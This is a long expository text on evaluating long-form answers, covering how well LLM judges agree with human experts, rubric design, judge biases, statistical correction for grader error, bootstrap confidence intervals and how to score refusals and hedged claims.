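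No measure did well on every kind of pair. BERTScore picked the preferred answer 61% of the time when both answers came from the 2021 system that Krishna and colleagues built, but 46% when one came from a person. Measures matched human judgements of a single quality better than overall preferences. QAFactEval, which generates questions about an answer and checks the replies against source documents, matched 69% of WebGPT's human judgements of factuality, but only 50% to 54% of the overall preferences.

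In a small trial, another version of GPT-3 chose between answers after seeing two judged examples. It matched the experts on about 40 of 49 pairs, but the trial included only pairs on which the experts had been unanimous.

For a larger test, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in *LFQA-E*. The English questions came from recent ELI5 threads and the Chinese ones from exam papers that were not online. The researchers kept a question only if two annotators approved its reference answer. To keep the answers in each pair close in quality, they matched human answers with similar votes or exam marks and took model answers from two models of similar strength.

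Annotators first picked out the key information in the reference, then chose the answer that contained more of it or declared a tie. Although these instructions set the criterion in advance, the annotators' kappa was about 0.65, no higher than that of Xu and colleagues' historians. Three more people, all with doctorates, then judged the pairs to provide a human benchmark. The figures below are the share of comparisons on which each judge matched the annotators.

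| Judge | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

The researchers' main comparison contains models of 2024 and early 2025, and o1-mini leads it. GPT-5 appears in an appendix.

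The models almost never recognised a tie. GPT-4o did best, finding only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. Missed ties explain little of the gap between models and humans, however. Ties must be about 3% or 4% of the English data, because ROUGE-1 hardly ever rates two answers equally and its English score rises only from 55.5% to 57.5% without the tied pairs. Without ties, o1-mini's average rises to 65.8%, still far below the human figure.

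Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of answer pairs that are close in quality. On the expert pairs from 2023, GPT-4o scored 70.0% and the open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 74.2%, each about 13 points higher than on LFQA-E. A judge that can't tell which of two nearly equal answers is better may still be able to tell a good answer from a poor one.

The models' most common errors were failing to pick out the key points and failing to discount irrelevant or false details. For a question about how police find a fugitive, GPT-4o marked down an answer that suggested tracing credit cards. Its stated reason was that this was ineffective according to the reference, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards.

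Some judges also made the same mistakes. If two judges are each right on 62% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.06. On the English questions, GPT-4o and o1-mini had a kappa of 0.43, which means they agreed on roughly 71% of pairs. Much of their agreement must therefore be shared errors. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had a kappa of 0.06, the value expected if their errors were unrelated.

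### What forum voters reward

Jahan and colleagues tried to find out which qualities predict people's choices. Their 1.3 million preferences cover about 300,000 questions and come mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Early comments collect votes simply because more people see them, so in the source dataset a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and scored higher.

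For a sample of 5,074 pairs, the researchers scored both answers on nine features, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. Judge models scored completeness, coherence, relevance, fluency and the use of examples, VeriScore scored factuality, and simpler programs handled qualities such as grammar. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted differences into a probability:

z = Σ weight × (first answer's score − second answer's score)

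probability that people prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Suppose answer B about rain, which is complete but contains a false sentence, gets 5 for completeness, and answer A, which stops halfway, gets 3. Suppose also that B's factual precision of 0.8 converts to 4.2 on the five-point scale and A's converts to 5. If the answers tie on everything else, z is 0.41 × 2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.78, and the formula gives B a 69% chance of winning. Correcting B's false sentence about tear-shaped drops would raise that by about one percentage point.

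The experts, by contrast, mentioned factual accuracy more than any other quality. One explanation is that forum voters can't check most facts and reward answers that read as complete and well organised. Another is that VeriScore's scores are noisy, which would shrink the weight of factuality even if voters cared about it. The negative weight on relevance is also hard to take literally. The researchers suggest that long, over-detailed answers earn high relevance scores and lose votes. Relevance may also overlap so much with coherence and completeness that its negative weight offsets part of theirs.

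The formula matched human choices on 68.3% of the test pairs. GPT-4o matched 69.4%, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%, differences that chance could produce on a test of this size. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine features raised its score only to 69.8%. The formula's weights can be inspected, but it still depends on language models, which supply five of its nine inputs directly and a sixth through VeriScore.

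### Position, length and consistency

Jahan and colleagues also tested the three judge models for biases unrelated to answer quality. They first swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, while Gemini's fell by 2.0 points and Llama's by 1.7. The change in accuracy can understate this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score about 50% in either order if the better answer was equally likely to be in either place. Counting how often a judge prefers a different answer after the swap is a better test.

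To check whether the models favored longer answers, the researchers looked at the pairs on which a model and the human voters disagreed. GPT-4o disagreed with the voters on 419 pairs and chose the longer answer in 248 of them (59%). The share was 57% for Gemini and 54% for Llama. This suggests a mild preference for length, though the right baseline depends on how often people chose the longer answer, because a judge can err toward length only when people chose the shorter one.

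A judge that prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, should also prefer answer 1 to answer 3. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of cases, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. A judge guessing at random would break it at least a quarter of the time.

Finally, they changed the answers' wording but not their meaning. In relative terms, replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3%, and adding small spelling errors lowered it by about 11%, from 69% to roughly 62%. People may also mark answers down for spelling errors, so part of this drop may not be a fault in the judge.

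### Three ways to put the question

An evaluator can ask judges to pick the better of two answers, score an answer from 1 to 5, or respond to a list of yes-or-no questions.

A preference judgement is the easiest to request, and it suits people who can recognise a better answer but cannot say how good it is. However, it does not explain the choice or show whether both answers are poor. A score rates one answer at a time, but graders use the scale differently. One may give answers A and B a 2 and a 3, while another gives them a 3 and a 5, so they agree that B is better but disagree on both scores.

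Yes-or-no checks give graders narrower decisions. For answer B, a grader would answer yes to "Does it explain how the droplets grow?" and no to "Is every statement true?" The grader doesn't have to weigh the false sentence against the complete explanation, because whoever assigned points to the checks has already done so. This leaves graders with less to disagree about. People may still disagree with how the rubric weights the checks, but an evaluator can read those weights.

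In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a judge model score essays and summaries. One asked for a single overall score, another scored each quality separately and combined the results, and a third used a checklist. Their own method, RULERS, turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to cite passages as evidence, and then adjusts the results to the human scale using 200 human-scored examples. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more, so on a five-point scale a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference.

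| Method | Essays, GPT-4o | Essays, GPT-4o mini | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Separate qualities | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Checklist | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The plain checklist did no better than a single overall score on essays, and on summaries the result depended on the model. RULERS did much better, but it was the only method in this comparison that had human scores to learn from. Hong and colleagues report that adjusting to the human scale doesn't account for the whole gain. These figures don't show that splitting a judgement into small checks by itself brings a model closer to people.

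The number of options matters too, since Deng and colleagues' judge model matched people less often on five grades than on two.

### Agreement on yes-or-no checks

Two studies from 2026 measure how reliably a judge can apply a finished rubric. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 checks for 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law, an average of 19 per question. Each check carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for wrong or unsafe statements. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. On answers by six models to 50 of the questions, it gave the same verdict as a human expert on 79.4% of checks, with a kappa of 0.589, averaged over three experts. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say whether the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors or from normal differences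 in legal opinion.

Errors on single checks partly cancel when an evaluator adds up the results. Qwen, the judge model, put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the experts did, so one or two of the 15 pairs were reversed. When three other judge models graded all 18 models in the benchmark, their rankings matched Qwen's on about 99% of pairs. This comparison is easier than the one with experts because the 18 models' scores run from 6% to 75%, so many pairs are too far apart to confuse.

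Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested newer judges on the long outputs of AI agents. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 checks on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and 843 on records of coding work averaging 49,400 tokens. The reports are more like long-form answers. Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers had first removed the roughly 6% of checks that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Removing them must have raised agreement, and is also good practice when writing a rubric.

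The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on checks that the output passes and on those it fails. They scored people by comparing their original labels with the final ones, which were set by settling disagreements.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
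| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

On research reports, the best model judge matched people, and nine of the 18 models scored above 90. These scores are much higher than the 60% or so on LFQA-E's close pairs, but the judges were released at different times and the tasks also differ. A check such as "Does the report give the date of the law?" can be answered from the text. Scores were lower on checks that needed more interpretation. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on checks of format and 86.4 on checks of reasoning.

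When the leading judges were wrong, they had usually accepted partial evidence as enough or added a requirement that the check didn't contain. On research reports, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16%. Claude was stricter there, while the other two more often accepted near misses.

How an evaluator runs the judge can matter as much as which judge it is. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2. Putting four or five checks in one prompt made little difference on research reports but lowered every model's accuracy on the much longer coding records, often by ten points or more. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and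 the errors that remained were ones the judge made every time.

### Judges that agree with one another

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether judge models disagree less about a check when its wording is clearer. The October 2026 test used five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and had the judges apply them to practice items. A model that saw no human grades then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

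The three datasets are SummEval, which has news summaries scored from 1 to 5, HealthBench, which has yes-or-no checks on medical conversations, and USR, which has short dialogues scored on a mix of scales. Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several graders and ordered scales. They measured the judges' agreement with people using a different statistic for each dataset, and a perfect score is 1 on all of them.

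| Dataset | Agreement among judges, before → after | Agreement with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| USR | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

Only the rise in agreement among judges on SummEval met the standard that the researchers had set in advance. The rise depended on rewriting the disputed clauses in particular, since rewriting other clauses as a control had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with people didn't detectably change on any of the three datasets. It was slightly lower on all three after the model rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the control clauses, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

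A rubric for a question about rain could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it asks whether an answer "explains how the droplets grow", and the judges disagree about an answer that mentions merging but not ice crystals. Rewriting the rubric to require both would make the judges agree. But if the people who graded the answers had accepted either one, the judges would now all wrongly fail this answer on that item.

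The rewriting model was one of the five judges, and three of the five came from one company, which may have led them to interpret the new wording similarly. The judges also ran at or near their lowest reasoning settings. HealthBench uses yes-or-no checks but had the lowest alpha of the three, so such checks don't guarantee agreement.

### Disagreement as noise and as difference of opinion

Xu and colleagues hold that much of the disagreement among their experts was not caused by error. Long answers can be good in many ways, and how much to value each quality is subjective, so they conclude that a single overall score isn't meaningful. Another view is that each pair has a better answer, which judges sometimes miss, so more training, clearer instructions and more votes should bring them together.

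The two views imply different limits on how often a judge model can match an expert. Two of Xu and colleagues' experts agreed 80% of the time. If their disagreement is all noise, and each expert finds the better answer with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.80 when p is 0.89. A perfect judge would then match an expert's choice 89% of the time. If experts are instead unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the other 40%, two of them would also agree on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of pairs. In that case, no judge could match a randomly chosen expert more than 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B's 74% on these pairs is 15 points below the limit in the first case and 6 points below it in the second.

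The agreement rate doesn't show whether judges disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they value different things. Asking the same person to judge the same pair of answers again a few weeks later would help, because someone who made a mistake may change their choice, while someone who values clarity over precision probably won't. The same test works on models. GPT-6 Luna gave a different score on about a quarter of repeat comparisons on SummEval, so part of its disagreement with other judges came from its own inconsistency.

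Some disagreements between judges come from factual mistakes and others from differing preferences, and the two tend to arise on different questions. If two graders disagree about whether raindrops are shaped like tears, they should look it up. Peng and colleagues settled such disputes by going back to the evidence. But evidence can't settle whether a false sentence in answer B should keep it from beating answer A. A science teacher might say it should, while a curious adult might say it shouldn't. If 60% of readers prefer B, reporting only that B won leaves out the other 40%.

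Xu and colleagues recommend judging qualities such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding separately. This keeps disagreements about how much each quality matters out of the measurements, but a developer choosing between two systems must still weigh the results. The system's intended readers are better placed to set those weights than whichever graders were available, and the right weights would probably differ between a hospital and a trivia site.

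## Turning judgements into a result that can be trusted

An evaluator can recheck in minutes that a program answers 80% of the questions in a span test correctly, and can trust that figure to within a point or so. Measuring how often experts prefer another program's paragraphs to human ones requires paying the experts, and a result of 62% could easily be off by ten points.

### How precise a score is

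The questions in a test are a sample of those that someone could have asked. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of the difference. For answers graded right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the score and n is the number of questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. With 10,000 questions and a span score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues found a 62% preference for GPT-3's answers across 75 pairs, so the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 75) = 0.056, or 5.6 points. The interval runs from 51% to 73%, which only just excludes an even split. Measuring that preference as precisely as the span score would take about 14,700 pairs.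 At the study's rate of $3.25 per judgement, this would cost about $48,000 and take at least 3,700 hours of experts' time.

The figure for the span test is a little optimistic, because the formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Span tests ask several questions about each passage, and a program that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

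clustered error² = standard error² + (1/n²) Σ (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)(s<sub>j</sub> − s̄)

Here s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub> are the scores on two different questions about the same passage, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. If scores on the same passage tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error grew from 0.44 to 1.34. If our 10,000 questions were as closely related as DROP's, our error would grow from 0.4 points to about 1.2, still far below 5.6.

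### How grader error shifts a score

More questions do not help if the grader makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge model passes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. If 60% of a system's answers are good, the judge passes 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 62% of them. In general,

observed pass rate = 0.20 + 0.70 × true pass rate

An observed 80% therefore means a true rate of 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel when two thirds of the answers are good, so it overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. A system with no good answers would still score 20%. The judge also shrinks the differences between systems, so the 18 points between observed rates of 62% and 80% correspond to a true difference of 26 points.

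Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

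Nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity in advance, so people have to grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Suppose they find 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, of which the judge passes 90 and 20. The judge then grades 1,000 more answers alone and passes 62%. The corrected rate is 60%, and its variance has three parts, one for each estimated quantity:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

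Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad answers that people labelled. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from 52% to 68%. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 59% to 65%, which is narrower only because it ignores the judge's mistakes.

Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first part of the variance. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the standard error here would still be 3.4 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also derives this limit. Without the judge, having the same people grade 200 randomly chosen answers would have given a standard error of 3.5 points.

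Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

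Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge to adjust a human score. Suppose people pass 58% of 200 randomly chosen answers, while the judge passes 60% of those 200 and 62% of the full set. The judge's lower pass rate on the 200 suggests that they were slightly worse than average, so the estimate rises to 58 + (62 − 60) = 60%. A refined version, PPI++, makes a smaller adjustment when the judge is unreliable.

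### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0.7 for the judge above, and as it approaches 0, the corrected rate becomes very unstable. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still have a low J. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes every answer is 90% accurate, but its J is 0.

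Comparing two systems is riskier, because the judge's error rates, measured against human labels on one system's answers, may not hold for the other's. Suppose 60% of system X's answers are good and 55% of system Y's, but the judge passes 35% of Y's bad answers and only 20% of X's because Y writes more fluently. The judge then passes 62% of X's answers and 65% of Y's, which puts the systems in the wrong order. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on X gives 60% and 65%, which widens Y's false lead.

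*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data. On biology questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's, and a comparison with shared labels confidently ranked the less accurate model first. PPI++, which uses separate labels for each system, performed better in the paper's simulations. Human labelling must therefore cover every system in the comparison, at least until the evaluator has shown that the judge performs similarly on all of them.

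That labelling takes a lot of time. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours on 2,458 checks, or about 12 minutes per check. At that rate, 200 labels per system would take 40 hours, although their reports and coding records were much longer than a paragraph.

The choice of judge also adds error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate the safety of 141 chatbot replies. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Suppose judges differ in leniency by about 3 points and the sampling error is 1.5 points. The total error is √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.4 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 3.0, while averaging three judges would reduce it to 2.3. Three judges can share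 a bias, though, so they don't replace the human labels.

### Checks within one answer

A rubric with 15 checks, applied to 100 questions, yields 1,500 verdicts, but the sample is effectively smaller than that because verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated. For example, Answer C, the list of definitions, misses all four key points about rain because it doesn't explain anything.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) measured the correlations between five rubric criteria across 210 attempts. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. By a standard approximation, an average correlation of r among m checks multiplies the variance of the pass rate by 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 15 checks had an average correlation of 0.60, the factor would be 9.4, and the 1,500 verdicts would give about as much information as 160 independent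 ones. The standard error of a 60% pass rate would be 3.9 points instead of 1.3. Checks on separate facts are probably less closely related than broad criteria, but even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the error to 2.0 points.

The evaluator can avoid estimating these correlations by resampling whole questions, a procedure called the bootstrap:

1. From the 100 questions, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
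2. For each question drawn, bring along every system's answer and all the verdicts on it.
3. Recompute the scores and the differences between systems.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling single verdicts instead of whole questions would treat the 1,500 verdicts as independent and make the interval too narrow. *Autorubric* (2026), a rubric-based grading system, resamples single verdicts, and the paper calls its intervals merely descriptive for that reason.

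Keeping the systems' answers together in step 2 also makes comparisons much more precise. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that merges three models' answers into one. On 100 research questions, the program averaged 70.98 and Claude Opus 5, one of the three models, averaged 70.52. The standard deviation across questions was more than 22 points, so treating the two averages as unrelated would give an interval of about 6 points on either side of the difference. Resampling paired questions gave an interval of −0.69 to 1.61, or 1.15 points on either side. Most of the variation came from some questions being harder than others, which affects both systems and cancels in the difference. The gain in precision is unusually large here because the merged answers drew on Claude's.

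The bootstrap can also account for grader error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers with replacement, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of human labels, and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The same steps work for long answers, with questions resampled instead of papers.

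### One number or several

Answer A, half an explanation with no mistakes, has a factual precision of 1.0 and a completeness of 0.5. Answer B, a complete explanation with one false sentence, has 0.8 and 1.0. Suppose a reader finds both perfectly clear and gives each 1.0 for clarity. The ranking then depends on the weights:

| Weights for truth, completeness and clarity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
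| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

B scores 0.2 lower than A on truth and 0.5 higher on completeness, so A scores higher overall only when truth has more than 2.5 times the weight of completeness. Reasonable weights could fall on either side of that ratio.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one quality make up for failure in another. With the second set of weights, answer C gets 0.80 for being true and clear, although it doesn't answer the question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and warns that it misdirects models trained to raise such a score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a more extreme example, where a response that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

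Wu and colleagues graded each criterion from 0 to 4 and gave undesirable features negative weights, so that these features lower an answer's score. In their example, one good feature has a weight of 10 and scores 4, and another has a weight of 5 and scores 2, which together earn 50 units out of a possible 60. A bad feature with a weight of −10 scores 3, which subtracts 30 units. The final score is 100 × (50 − 30) / 60 = 33.3.

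Unequal weights also help. Chen and colleagues set GAMUT's weights so that the essential content alone earns roughly a passing score. An evaluator can test the weights by calculating the share of the score an answer keeps when it fails one essential check and passes all the others. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this failure score retention. With 15 equally weighted checks, it would be 93%.

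In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, changing how criteria were weighted and combined brought no consistent improvement. If good answers tend to do well on every criterion, as the correlations among criteria suggest, most sets of weights will produce similar rankings. Weights still matter for pairs like A and B, where one answer is better on truth and the other on completeness.

The second option is to set a minimum for factual precision and rank only the answers that meet it. With a minimum of 0.9, B drops out and A wins. With 0.75, both qualify and B wins on completeness. This stops good organisation from making up for false claims, but small measurement errors can decide which answers qualify. Splitting B's sentences into finer claims raised its precision from 0.80 to 0.92 earlier, which would put it above the 0.9 minimum even though the answer itself had not changed. It would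 be safer to apply the minimum only to the vital claims, all of which are true in B.

The third option is to report truth, completeness and clarity separately, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and let the reader choose between A and B. An evaluator can help by publishing the weighting at which the choice changes. Here, B is better unless truth matters more than 2.5 times as much as completeness.

### Refusals and hedged answers

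Short-answer tests often reward guessing over "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

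The same rule can apply to each statement in a paragraph. Suppose a key point earns 1 point and a false claim loses L points. Answer A has two key points and no false claims, so it scores 2, while answer B has four key points and one false claim, so it scores 4 − L. B scores higher if L is 1 and lower if L is 3. The answers tie when L is 2, a penalty that suits readers who want each statement to be at least two-thirds certain. A required level of certainty is easier to discuss with a developer than an abstract weight for truth.

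A complete refusal has a completeness of 0, but it contains no claims, so its factual precision is undefined. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, which rewards a system for declining hard questions. Suppose a system would have a precision of 0.9 on 60 easy questions and 0.6 on 40 hard ones. Its average is 0.78 if it answers everything and 0.90 if it declines the hard ones. The share of questions declined should therefore be reported with the precision. Other scoring methods can penalize refusals too much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that the ten-point scale of WildBench, a test of chatbots, may rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented facts.

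Hedged claims are harder to score. If answer B said that raindrops "may be" shaped like tears, a grader could count the claim as false, which leaves precision at 0.8 and gives no credit for the hedge. Ignoring the claim would raise precision to 1.0, but a program could then avoid penalties by adding "may" to every doubtful statement. Counting a hedged claim as half a claim gives 4 / 4.5 = 0.89. None of these rules is clearly right, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing any answers.

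### A checklist

The order of these steps matters, because an evaluator who writes the key points or picks the weights after seeing the results can favour a system without meaning to.

| Step | For long answers | For a span test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle what counts as complete | List the key points and mark the vital ones. | Skip. The marked spans do this. |
| 2. Choose the standard of truth | Decide whether claims must be true, supported by the supplied documents or supported by the cited ones. Set the rules for false claims, refusals and hedges. | Skip, apart from a rule for questions with no answer. |
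| 3. Decide how to combine the scores | Fix the weights or the minimum standard, or plan to report each quality separately. | Skip. |
| 4. Test the judge against people | Have people grade a random sample of every system's answers. Measure the judge separately on good and bad ones. | Skip if a script compares the strings. |
| 5. Run the baselines | Score a copied question, an answer to a different question and a human answer. | Score a program that declines every question, if some have no answer. |
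| 6. Estimate the uncertainty | Resample whole questions, compare systems on the same questions and include the judge's error. | Resample whole passages. |
| 7. Report the result | Give the scores with intervals, the average length, the share declined, the numbers of questions and human labels, and the judge's exact version and prompt. | Give the score with its interval and the numbers of questions and passages. |

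Wu and colleagues' records show why the last step should include answer length and model version. Their merging program beat a simpler one by 1.87 points, but its answers were longer, averaging 4,746 words against 4,101. The writing model's provider also returned two different version labels during the experiment. On the 68 questions where the labels matched, the simpler program led by 1.69 points.
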